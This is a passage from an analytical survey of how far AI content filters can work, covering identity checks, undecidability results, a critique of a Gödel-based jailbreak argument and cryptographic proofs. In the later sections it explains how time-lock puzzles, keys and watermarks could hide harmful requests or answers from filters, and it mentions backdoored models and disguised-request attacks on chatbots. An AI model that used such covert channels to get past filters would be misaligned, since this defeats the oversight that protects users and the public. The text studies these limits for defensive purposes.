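Identity checks make new accounts harder to obtain. Wybitul estimates that established services can verify a user for a one-time cost under $2. The tasks in Sun and colleagues' study had two to six parts, so an attacker who wanted a separate account for each part would need up to six verified identities. The attacker could get them through stolen documents, borrowed accounts or accomplices. Verifying who someone is also doesn't establish what they intend to do. Wybitul expects these checks to work mainly by deterring people and leaving a record for investigators,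 but the record helps only after a false negative has occurred.

For riskier knowledge, Wybitul suggests requiring a professional credential, such as government certification to handle dangerous pathogens. As an upper limit on the inconvenience, Wybitul considers requiring verification for every question related to pathogens, which would affect only about 0.85% of queries. But the people affected would include most of those who need such answers for their work. Researchers in countries without a recognized certificate could lose access altogether, and a database linking names to sensitive questions could leak.

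*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context* also recommends trusted credentials, provided that they are hard to copy and predict how people will use the answers. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of presenting a valid credential, and the filter answers 90% of requests that include one and refuses all others. The attacker's chance of success on a first attempt drops from 90% to 0.9%, and attackers without a credential can't improve their chances by rewording. But about ten in every 1,000 attackers would have a credential and could keep asking. To reach zero false negatives while still answering professionals, the designer needs a credential that no attacker can obtain, steal or misuse.

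Companies that vet users therefore often keep monitoring them. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a French trade press report, security specialists in Anthropic's program accept closer monitoring in return for access without the usual filters. The program has three tiers, so a team can apply for only as much access as its work requires.

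Vetting can also exclude far more people than the attackers it targets. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline for everyone. Two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return, but only for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

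## What undecidability and incompleteness rule out

Even with a precise definition of harm and full knowledge of every sender, a filter may be unable to determine which texts meet the definition. Some yes-or-no questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly on every input, and many questions about what a computer program will do are undecidable. People often ask AI models to write code, and a policy may forbid code that does harm when run. Every program is either harmful or safe under such a policy, but no filter can correctly determine which for all programs.

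### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. A short proof starts by assuming that such an algorithm, D, exists. A programmer could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses D to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. G runs forever if D outputs yes, and stops if D outputs no. When G is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if D predicts that it will stop, and stops if D predicts that it will run forever. D is wrong in both cases, so no such algorithm exists.

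In 1953, H. G. Rice extended this result by proving that every property that depends only on a program's behavior is undecidable, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Rice's theorem concerns the results that programs return, but a program can delete files without returning a result. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, therefore prove a version for the actions that programs perform.

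The proof turns a filter into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose a filter could always tell whether a program ever deletes the user's files. Take any program e and write a new program that does two things:

1. It runs e internally, without any visible action.
2. If e stops, it deletes the user's files.

The new program is harmful exactly when e stops. We could therefore use the filter's verdict to determine, for every e, whether e stops, which is impossible. The same proof works for other properties if we replace the file deletion with any program that has the property. If a program that does nothing has the property, step 2 uses a program that lacks it instead.

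The theorem doesn't cover properties that depend on more than the actions a program performs. For example, a filter can find out whether a program deletes files within its first 1,000 steps by running it for 1,000 steps in isolation.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that nobody can classify as safe or unsafe. The program searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. In Pérez-Acle's tests, the program did nothing forbidden in a million steps, but no number of harmless steps would prove it safe.

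### Cohen's argument about viruses

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen showed that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a virus, a result that Amer and colleagues list among the forerunners of their own. For any given virus detector, Cohen described a program that runs the detector on the program's own text and spreads only if the detector clears it. Flagging this program is a false positive because the program then never spreads, and clearing it is a false negative because the program then does spread.

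A detector with zero false negatives has to flag Cohen's program, which then does nothing. The argument shows that such a detector has at least one false positive, but it doesn't show that any virus gets past it.

Pérez-Acle uses a similar program to estimate how long the wrongly blocked program has to be. In this argument, a rulebook of n bits covers only safe programs and backs each one with evidence that a computer can check. The program searches the rulebook for evidence that the program itself is safe, and performs a forbidden action if it finds any. Because the rulebook covers no harmful programs, the search never succeeds, so the program is safe even though the rulebook doesn't cover it.

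Since this program contains a copy of the rulebook, it is about n bits long. A filter with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes, so a program containing a copy of it would be far too long to submit as a prompt. Shorter programs may also defeat the filter, but this construction doesn't produce them.

### From programs to content filters

Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to filters for language models. A provider that wants to block malware has to judge code by what it does. If the policy permits some behaviors and forbids others, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is permissible. A computer can easily recognize which texts are programs, so a filter that was right about every text would also be right about every program, which is impossible.

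Amer and colleagues generalize this by showing that if a model can output every possible string, a filter with no errors of either kind exists exactly when the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, every filter is wrong about infinitely many outputs, because a programmer could correct finitely many errors by adding a list of exceptions, which would make the policy decidable. The model doesn't need to be able to output every string, as long as it can output the programs used in the proof of Rice's theorem.

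Randomizing the filter doesn't help. For an undecidable policy, any randomized filter that always reaches a verdict is wrong at least half the time on some output. Otherwise, a computer could decide the policy by following every possible sequence of coin tosses and giving the more likely verdict.

Whether a policy is decidable depends on what it forbids, as these cases from Amer and colleagues show.

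| What the policy forbids | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| Texts that contain a phrase from a list | Yes |
| Programs that perform a forbidden action within a fixed number of steps | Yes |
| Programs that ever perform a forbidden action | No |
| False statements about whole numbers that use only addition | Yes |
| False statements about whole numbers that use addition and multiplication | No |

Most of what content filters look for has not been shown to be undecidable. Applying Rice's proof to instructions for nerve gas would require writing, for each program e, a text that is harmful exactly when e halts. A text such as "if program e halts, follow this recipe" doesn't work, because it gives the reader the recipe either way, so a filter can block it without knowing whether e halts.

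Amer and colleagues extend the result to harm done by whoever receives a message, but only for an idealized recipient that carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They point out that people don't follow instructions this way and that the result "is not a theorem about persuasion".

### Passing only some of the safe programs

A filter can have zero false negatives despite undecidability, because it doesn't have to pass every safe program. It can reject every program outside a decidable set that contains no harmful ones. For example, it might accept only programs written in a language that has no command for deleting files or for running other software. If a filter can calculate a program's running time from its text, it can also run the program to the end in isolation and pass it if it does nothing forbidden.

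If the policy is undecidable, a filter that passes no harmful programs must block infinitely many safe ones. If it blocked only finitely many, a programmer could list them as exceptions, and the filter would then decide the policy. There is also no best filter, because Pérez-Acle's construction takes any such filter and produces a safe program that it blocks. The designer can permit that program, but the construction then produces another for the new filter.

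The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) concludes that theorems like Rice's "deny 100%-guarantees for security". This is true of a method that must classify every program correctly, but a designer who lets the filter reject programs it can't classify can still guarantee that every program it passes is safe.

No general procedure can tell, for every filter, whether it has zero false negatives. Amer and colleagues show this with a filter that passes a text if some program e stops within as many steps as the text has characters, and blocks it otherwise. If e never stops, the filter blocks everything and so has no false negatives. If e does stop, the filter passes every sufficiently long text, including harmful ones. A procedure that could always tell which filters have zero false negatives could therefore solve the halting problem. Designers avoid this problem by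 choosing a filter simple enough to prove safe.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no finite blacklist can contain every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many of them. This holds for a list of individual programs, but a short rule, such as a ban on every program that contains a certain command, can block infinitely many.

### Which mistakes finite evidence can prevent

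Pérez-Acle compares three kinds of rule by what a finite amount of evidence can prove about a program.

| Rule | Can evidence expose every violation? | Can evidence clear every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Anyone can prove that a program performs a forbidden action by naming the step where it does. A safe program has no such step, and no amount of watching it rules out a later violation. Under the rule about secrets, two reports that have matched so far may differ later. If one report is shorter, the program may have finished, which would be a leak, or it may just be slow. Under the third rule, a program that hasn't answered a request might still do so, and one that has answered every request so far might ignore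 the next.

With unlimited time, a filter for forbidden actions could detect every harmful program. A real filter has to give a verdict at some point, even on programs it hasn't proved safe or harmful. If it passes them, an attacker can write a program that waits until the test is over. Blocking them all avoids false negatives but also rejects some safe programs.

Monitoring programs as they run can avoid this choice. Amer and colleagues describe a monitor that checks each action just before a program performs it and stops the program if the action is forbidden. Such a monitor makes no errors of either kind, because it only has to recognize the next action, not predict all later ones. This requires that the monitor can detect and stop every action and that someone has listed the forbidden ones. It doesn't help when the text itself is harmful, because the monitor would have to classify the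 text before delivering it, just as a filter does.

### How much a cautious filter has to block

A filter can block infinitely many safe texts and still rarely block one in use. For any probability distribution over a model's outputs and any small positive number δ, Amer and colleagues show that some filter has zero false negatives and blocks a safe output with probability below δ. The filter passes only the safe texts in a finite set whose total probability is above 1 − δ.

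If δ is one in a million, this filter blocks fewer than one in a million outputs by mistake. The average is the right measure even with adversaries, because no harmful text gets through and the errors affect only harmless users, who don't choose their texts to make the filter fail. Undecidability alone therefore sets no minimum on the false-positive rate of a filter with zero false negatives.

But someone has to find out which texts in the set are safe. If the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can do this for every finite set, because such an algorithm could judge any text by treating it as a set of one. The set would also have to be enormous, because people rarely send the same long text twice.

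Pérez-Acle suggests a less demanding goal than classifying every program. A filter needs only a checkable set that contains every program it must pass and none that it must block. It can pass or block any other safe program. For example, if a company's customers only need programs that finish within a time known in advance, a filter can pass all the programs they need with zero false negatives. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the theoretical obstacle comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones.

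Amer and colleagues warn that blocking safe texts can be dangerous. For example, a security tool might withhold an unfamiliar method that would have revealed a vulnerability. They also recommend replacing a rule such as "never output X", where X is defined by meaning or effect, with a tolerated error rate for a given kind of use and a given adversary. Their theorem supports this advice if the rule also requires the filter to pass everything harmless, but a filter can fully satisfy a rule that only forbids X by blocking more than X.

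### Inputs of limited length

Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many programs with no limit on time or memory, whereas real filters read texts of limited length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5000 strings of 1,000 tokens. A finite table could list the correct verdict for every string, so a perfect filter for texts of this length exists in principle. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that, with limited inputs and memory, Rice's theorem "does not technically apply".

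Knowing that a correct table exists doesn't provide a way to fill it in. The program that tests Goldbach's conjecture is far shorter than 1,000 tokens, but on a machine with unlimited memory, the correct verdict on it depends on whether the conjecture is true. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, a correct filter exists for each maximum text length, but no algorithm can produce the filter from the length. Such an algorithm would make the policy decidable, because any text could be judged by producing the filter for its length and running it.

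Once the machine's memory is also limited, a computer can fill in the table. A machine with b bits of memory can be in at most 2^b states. If a program runs for more than 2^b steps without outside input, the machine must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same steps forever. Monitoring the program for that long therefore reveals everything it will ever do. But even one kilobyte of memory allows about 10^2466 states.

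*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the same distinction. Exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, but the problem can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast way to solve PSPACE-hard problems. Certifying a safety property for all possible finite systems at once is undecidable, by Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem. A filter's designer is usually protecting one system, so the single-system result is the relevant one.

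A time limit on programs makes checking more practical, because if the limit is T steps, the filter can run a program for T steps and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can be much faster than this on every program. If a checker always finished well before the limit, an attacker could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and still has time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted. A filter might therefore need about an hour of computing to check code that may run for an hour.

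Glukhov and colleagues argue that judging a prompt with complicated instructions can amount to an undecidable problem, because only running the model reveals the outcome. But a language model with a limit on the length of its answers always stops, so an output filter can judge the finished answer. This takes computing time, but it doesn't require solving the halting problem.

The number of possible strings is also a poor guide to how hard they are to classify. A few lines of code can check any of the 10^5000 strings for a banned word, without a lookup table. However, nearly all ways of dividing the strings into harmful and harmless require a filter of about 10^5000 bits, because there are 2^(10^5000) such divisions and at most 2^n filters that are n bits long. The policies that people write are exceptions, since they can be stated in a few pages. For finite inputs, what matters is whether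 a computer can apply a particular policy quickly, and a short policy is not necessarily quick to apply.

### Vassilev's argument from incompleteness

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a stronger conclusion from a related result in logic, Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. His December 2025 preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

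Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms that a computer can list is enough to prove every true statement about whole numbers. This limits any filter that must block false mathematical statements. If the filter passes only what it can prove, it has no false negatives, but Amer and colleagues show that it must also block infinitely many true statements.

Vassilev uses a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It concerns the complexity of a string, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. For most strings of a million random bits, the shortest program is nearly as long as the string itself. According to Brcic and Yampolskiy's summary of Chaitin's result, every formal system has a limit beyond which it can't prove how complex a string is.

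In Vassilev's setting, a policy Π blocks a set of prompts Γ. A checker C takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. Vassilev uses "checker" as a general term for guardrails of all kinds. Theorem 2 in the preprint states that for any checker there is a true statement that it can't verify with any proof. The proof has five steps:

1. For a whole number n, let T(x) be the statement that every algorithm that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits.
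2. There are only finitely many algorithms of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Γ is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless sentences to it. So T(x) is true for infinitely many prompts x in Γ.
3. Consider a search program that goes through all the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. It outputs the first prompt x for which the checker accepts a proof of T(x).
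4. Only the number n in this program varies, and writing it down takes about log₂ n bits. If the rest of the program is one million bits long and n is two million, the whole program has about 1,000,021 bits, which is fewer than n.
5. If the search program ever output a prompt x, then x would have an algorithm shorter than n bits and T(x) would be false. But the checker accepts proofs only of true statements. So the search never finds anything, and the checker can't verify T(x) for any x, even though T(x) is true for infinitely many.

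This is Chaitin's proof applied to blocked prompts instead of all strings, and it does establish that some truths about these prompts are unprovable. Vassilev then concludes that there are "adversarial prompts that will evade any policy" and make the system release harmful information.

### Why the conclusion about jailbreaks doesn't follow

The unprovable statement is about a prompt's complexity, which a filter doesn't need to know to block the prompt. Suppose a filter blocks every prompt that contains the word "anthrax", and someone submits this word followed by a million random characters. The filter probably can't prove that no short program generates the prompt, but it can still find the word and block the prompt. Vassilev mentions a more relevant kind of statement, that x is an adversarial prompt the policy deems unacceptable, but the proof doesn't show that any such statement is unprovable.

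The prompts in the proof also come from Γ, which Vassilev defines as the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so none of them gets past the filter. The search program in step 3 requires a procedure that recognizes the prompts in Γ, and a filter that uses the same procedure will block them all.

One could instead read Γ as the set of prompts that the policy forbids, whether or not the guardrails catch them. The argument would then also have to assume that the guardrails can't prove some of these prompts harmful, and that they pass any prompt they can't prove harmful. The first assumption is false for some important policies. For example, if the policy forbids programs that perform a certain action, every harmful program has a finite proof of harm, because a checker can run it up to the forbidden step. The second assumption is the designer's choice, and the designer could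 instead block any prompt that the guardrails can't prove safe.

Hasan (2026) proves in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that a verifier that never certifies a violation will fail to certify some compliant cases once their Kolmogorov complexity exceeds a threshold. The more cautious design, a filter that passes only certified cases, would therefore block some safe cases but let nothing harmful through.

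The filter that blocks everything is a counterexample to Vassilev's inference. It is a finite rule, and its Γ is the set of all prompts. Every step of the proof still works, so there are still truths about the complexity of prompts that no checker can verify, but no prompt gets past the filter. Theorem 2 can therefore be true of a system that nobody can jailbreak, so it doesn't imply that every system can be jailbroken.

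Vassilev presents it as a strength that the theorem assumes only that AI systems compute, while other impossibility results depend on strong assumptions. But the theorem would need one more assumption, about the harmless prompts that the filter must pass.

### The version for finite windows

Vassilev also states a theorem for real systems, where the model's context window limits the length of a prompt. The number of blocked prompts is then finite, so step 2 can fail, because the algorithms of n bits or fewer may together be able to output every blocked prompt. If they can, T(x) is false for all of these prompts. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in this case because the checker accepts no proof of T(x). But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify, and a correct checker should never accept a proof of a false one.

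For large filters, this trivial case appears to be the only one the proof covers. A program can output any prompt by containing a copy of it, so a prompt's complexity is at most its length plus a small constant. T(x) can therefore be true only if n is less than roughly the length of the longest prompt. But the contradiction in step 5 requires n to be larger than the length of the search program, which contains the checker. Both conditions can hold only if the longest prompt is longer than the checker.

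Vassilev puts the average token at four characters, so at eight bits per character, a window of one million tokens holds 32 million bits. A filter with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 128 billion bits, 4,000 times as many as the longest prompt. Unless somebody can compress the filter to a tiny fraction of its size, no value of n meets both conditions. According to the proof, its search program becomes much shorter than n as n grows, but with a finite window, n can't grow that far without making T(x) false for every prompt.

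Vassilev is also right that a finite context window allows too many possible prompts for any organization to test them all. This practical point doesn't depend on the theorem.

### NIST's account and its advice

*IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026 as Vassilev (2026). This version's abstract no longer mentions Gödel or practical remedies, but still refers to "information-theoretic limitations" on the robustness of AI security. A NIST news release in June mentioned Gödel again. It quotes Vassilev as saying there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust", and describes guardrails as the same kind of system as a finite set of axioms.

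Unlike a set of axioms, which can leave a statement neither proved nor disproved, a filter has to either pass or block each text. Its designer decides what happens in unsettled cases, so although incompleteness can force the filter to make mistakes, those mistakes don't have to be false negatives.

Trade coverage, such as Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, repeated NIST's account without examining the proof. There appears to be no published criticism of Vassilev's theorem.

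In its release, NIST advises companies to employ red teams, people who look for new adversarial prompts before attackers find them, and to keep updating their guardrails against the prompts these teams discover. It also advises companies to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

This advice is sensible because companies don't know all the prompts that defeat their filters, but the theorem doesn't support it. If the theorem did show what NIST says, it would apply to every updated set of guardrails as much as to the original. Updates are useful because they make attacks take more effort, as Vassilev also argues, and one can measure that effect without relying on Gödel.

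The third part of the advice helps more with some harms than with others. A company can close a hijacked account or restore deleted files after an attack, but it can't take back instructions for a chemical weapon once someone has read them. For requests like that, it has more reason to accept the false positives of a filter that blocks whatever it can't prove safe.

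## Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter can also fail because it has too little time. A slow procedure might recognize every harmful prompt, but a chatbot's filter has to finish quickly. In July 2025, Ball and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that some models respond to harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. They presented a revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), at the machine learning conference ICLR.

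### One-way functions and time-lock puzzles

A one-way function is quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer quickly recover the primes from their product.

A time-lock puzzle is a problem that its maker can solve quickly, while everyone else needs a set amount of time, even with many computers working in parallel. The puzzle in the proof dates from 1996. Its maker multiplies two primes, p and q, to get n, then picks a number r and publishes n and r. The solution is

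s = r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone without the primes has to square r t times in a row, and can't split up the work because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The maker can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which gives the same answer.

Suppose p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Ten squarings modulo 77 turn 2 into 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and then 16. The maker calculates that 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and gets 2^4 = 16 directly. If t is a billion and n has 2,048 bits, the slow method takes a billion squarings and the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications.

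Two sources of text are computationally indistinguishable within a time limit if every procedure that meets the limit does at most negligibly better than chance at telling them apart. Cryptographers measure how well a procedure does this by its advantage, the difference between the rates at which it flags texts from the two sources.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. In MIT Technology Review's *Inside the quest for unbreakable encryption* (2023), the computer scientist Rafael Pass calls the question of whether they do the most important problem. Nobody has proved that the 1996 puzzle has no shortcut either, and a large quantum computer could find its primes. Newer puzzles may withstand quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues (2025) left open whether their theorem extends to all of them.

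*What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) discusses whether such assumptions will stay credible as AI gets better at finding attacks. AI has already helped improve attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. A fast way to solve time-lock puzzles would invalidate the proof, but it wouldn't show that fast filters can be perfect.

### The theorem

The main theorem concerns a filter that reads only the prompt and a model that can do about t steps of computing per token. It has these premises:

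- Innocent prompts are varied. A program G, which stands in for honest users, generates them with enough randomness to hold a puzzle.
- The filter passes prompts from G with high probability.
- The filter takes far fewer steps than the model, growing more slowly than t^ε for some ε between 0 and 1.
- The model is a suitable one. For any model M, the proof constructs a modified model M′ that is not much slower.
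- Time-lock puzzles are secure, and harmful requests are a small share of all the messages that somebody could hide.

The theorem then guarantees a fast program G′ that turns any harmful request m from a given set into an innocent-looking prompt. M′ responds to this prompt almost exactly as M would respond to m. On prompts from G, M′ nearly always behaves like M. No filter within the time limit can tell the prompts of G′ from those of G with more than a small advantage δ, which shrinks as the puzzle's numbers get longer.

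Suppose a filter blocks a share β of innocent prompts. It can then block at most β + δ of the disguised ones, so its false-negative rate on them is at least

1 − β − δ

If β is 1% and δ is 0.1%, at least 98.9% of the disguised prompts get through. A filter that catches all of them has to block at least 99.9% of the prompts from G.

The theorem is stronger in one respect than Cohen's argument about viruses, in which the programmer writes a different program for each detector. Here, a single pair of M′ and G′ works against every filter that runs within the time limit, including filters whose designers trained them by trying out prompts on M′.

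### How a message can hide in ordinary text

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a computer then uses random bits to choose one. Different random bits therefore lead to different texts. The proof replaces the random bits behind a prompt with bits that carry a message:

1. G′ encrypts the harmful request m with a key that is the solution to a time-lock puzzle. To any procedure too fast to solve the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
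2. G′ generates a prompt in the same way as G, but uses these bits in place of random ones.
3. M′ works backward from the prompt to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts m and answers it.

Step 3 is possible only if a reader can recover the bits from the finished text. Suppose a token has a probability of 1/4, so two random bits decide whether to use it. The bits 00 select the token, and 01, 10 and 11 reject it. After a rejection, a reader can't tell which of the three pairs caused it. Ball and colleagues designed a text generation method that carries this leftover randomness, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, into the next choice, so a reader can eventually recover the bits from the whole text.

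A fast filter can't tell disguised prompts from innocent ones. If it could, anyone could use it to tell a puzzle from random bits without solving the puzzle. They would generate a prompt from the bits they were given and run the filter on it. Both steps are fast, so this would contradict the assumption that fast procedures can't tell a puzzle from random bits.

M′ also extracts bits from innocent prompts, but these bits decrypt to a random string. Such a string is rarely a harmful request, so M′ almost always answers innocent prompts normally.

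The prompt must be long enough to hold all of this. If n has 2,048 bits, n and r alone take up about 4,000 bits. With 100 sensible choices for each token, a token can carry about 6.6 bits, so the prompt would have more than 600 tokens. A smaller n would fit into a shorter prompt, but the filter might then be able to find its prime factors. The theorem doesn't apply to a system that accepts only a short list of inputs, such as a menu of 200 questions, because a choice from that menu carries less than 8 bits.

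### Separable in principle, confusable in practice

A procedure with enough time could do everything M′ does and read the hidden request. Disguised and innocent prompts almost never have the same text, so the conflict graph has almost no lines between them. But every filter within the time limit does about as badly as if the two kinds of prompt shared all their texts. Its probabilities of handling an innocent prompt correctly and a disguised prompt correctly add up to at most 1 + δ, compared with 1 for messages that share a text.

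One could draw a graph for each time limit, with a line between two sources of text if no filter within the limit can tell them apart. Raising the limit can only remove lines. Unlike the lines in Shannon's graphs, these have to join sources instead of individual texts, because a fast filter can always tell two particular texts apart by storing a copy of one. The graphs also depend on how likely each text is, which doesn't affect zero-error capacity.

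The theorem's limit on a filter's computation may be far below what real filters use. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable ε exists. If ε were 1/2 and the model took a trillion steps per token, the theorem would cover filters that take well under a million steps, or a millionth of the model's computation. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's earlier filters added 23% to the computation needed to run the model. The theorem describes how computation grows and doesn't set a threshold for any particular product, but it doesn't clearly cover a filter with a quarter of the model's computing power. A stronger assumption, that solving the puzzle takes time proportional to t, might extend the result to filters closer to the model in computing power.

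### Shared keys and the one-time pad

Ball and colleagues also prove versions in which M′ holds a secret key. These work against any polynomial-time filter, even one slower than the model. Polynomial time means that the filter's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length.

| Version | What M′ has | Assumption | Filters it defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-lock puzzle | More time than the filter | The puzzle is secure | Filters much faster than the model |
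| Public key | A private key that matches a published one | Public-key encryption exists | All polynomial-time filters |
| Short shared key | A secret key that the attacker also has | One-way functions exist | All polynomial-time filters |
| One-time pad | A shared secret key as long as the message | None | All filters without the key |

In the public-key version, anyone can encrypt a request with the published key, but only M′ can decrypt it. The filter also has the published key, but can't decrypt the request with it.

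A one-time pad combines each bit of a message with one bit of a random key, giving 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. The message 1011 and the key 0110 give 1101. But 1101 could also have come from the message 0000 and the key 1101, or from any other four-bit message with a suitable key. The result is as random as the key, so someone without the key can learn nothing about the message from it, even with unlimited computing time.

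However long a filter runs, it can't decode a one-time pad, because the same text is innocent under some keys and harmful under others, and the filter lacks the information to tell which key was used. The one-time pad is therefore the only version that adds permanent lines to the conflict graph. It is similar to the re-encoding argument of Glukhov and colleagues, in which the user may know any transformation. With enough time, the filter could break the other three versions by trying every short key, working out the private key from the public one, or doing all the squarings.

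The pad is secure for only one message. If an attacker used the same key for two prompts, the filter could compare the prompts' bits and learn where the messages differ. With a short key and a one-way function, the attacker can make many prompts.

In all of these versions, somebody has to build the key into the model. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes how a company that develops a model for a client could insert a backdoor and sell the key that activates it. The results with keys therefore matter most to people who use a model they have no reason to trust.

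### Output filters and a hidden standard of harm

In the main theorem, M′ answers the hidden request in plain text. An output filter that recognizes harmful answers could still block the answer, so the theorem doesn't rule out a system with both input and output filters.

Ball and colleagues prove a different theorem for output filters. They define harm by a function H that scores each answer, and neither the model nor the filter has access to H while running. Starting from any model M and any H, they construct a new model M′ and a new standard H′. M′ uses a puzzle to hide a harmful message in an ordinary-looking answer, just as G′ hid a request in a prompt. H′ solves the puzzle, finds the message and scores the answer as harmful. This works even if the filter has more time than the model, because M′ can make a puzzle that takes anyone else much longer to solve.

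They interpret H′ as the outside world, where some harm becomes apparent only after people act on an answer. Their example is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize.

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, point out that the proof changes the standard of harm along with the model, so that a covert channel connects the two. This greatly limits how far the theorem applies to a fixed policy. If the policy forbids instructions for nerve gas, a poem with instructions locked inside it does no harm until a reader unlocks them. If a user can spend a day unlocking them and the filter has only a second, passing the poem would be a real false negative. But this requires a model that locks its answers.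 In the formal theorem, M′ produces answers that contain the hidden message without any user asking for it.

Villa and colleagues also prove that a system in which one component proposes answers and another checks them is secure if each component meets its own definition of security. They don't prove that a secure checker exists, and they cite Ball and colleagues as a reason to expect that such a checker may need about as much computing power as the component it checks.

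### Filters that rewrite prompts

A filter could reword every prompt to try to destroy any hidden message. Ball and colleagues connect this defense to watermarks, hidden patterns in text that a program with the right key can detect. Suppose a watermark survives certain edits, such as replacing some words with synonyms. The attacker can then watermark a prompt, and M′ can give a harmful answer whenever it detects the mark. A filter that can make only those edits must either leave the mark in place or reject the prompt. Because it can't tell marked prompts from innocent ones, it can't reject the marked ones without also rejecting innocent ones.

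This result depends on how much editing the watermark can withstand, and no known watermark survives every edit. The theorem doesn't rule out a filter that keeps a prompt's meaning but changes its wording enough to remove the watermark.

### Some models or all models

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. The theorem is narrower. It shows that for every model M there is a modified model M′ that fast filters can't protect, but it doesn't show that they can't protect M itself. Gluch, who helped prove the theorem, and colleagues say explicitly in lecture notes from April 2026 that it doesn't show that a given deployed model can be jailbroken.

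M′ is also a language model only in a broad sense. In the proof, any algorithm that outputs probabilities for the next token counts as one. M′ includes special instructions to look for puzzles and answer what they contain, and it needs a description of G to recover the bits behind a prompt. Companies don't knowingly train their models to do this.

Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body, such as a government, may have to filter models whose internals it can't inspect. A filter meant for all models fails if it fails for one of them. This is a good argument against certifying a single filter that uses little computing power for every model. It is weaker for a company that filters its own model, since the company can examine how it trained the model and what the model does internally.

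They also reply that contrived flaws have often foreshadowed real attacks. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network by exploiting a flaw that had once seemed a theoretical curiosity. The example shows that contrived flaws can matter, but not which ones will. The cases also differ, because the Ethereum flaw was a programming mistake, whereas M′ works as its designer intended.

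Attacks on commercial chatbots provide more direct evidence that the gap in computing power between filter and model matters. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers inspired by the theorem got several of these chatbots to answer disguised requests that the models could decode but the filters couldn't. Nobody had built those models to help an attacker. But a filter that learns to decode a particular disguise can block requests that use it, so these attacks lack the theorem's guarantee of getting past every fast filter.

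Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a minimum rate of harmful answers in practice. As they allowed filters more queries to the model, the rate fell, then leveled off above zero. This is weak evidence for a fundamental limit because they identified harm by keywords, which can flag harmless text and miss harmful text. Also, the results cover only a few kinds of filter, and better ones might not level off at the same rate.

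### Filters that read the model's internals

The theorem applies to filters that treat the model as a black box. M′ must solve the puzzle before it can answer, and its computation then contains the decrypted request. A filter that reads the right part of that computation could find the request without doing any squarings itself. It would still need to run alongside the model, because the request stays encrypted until the model has solved the puzzle.

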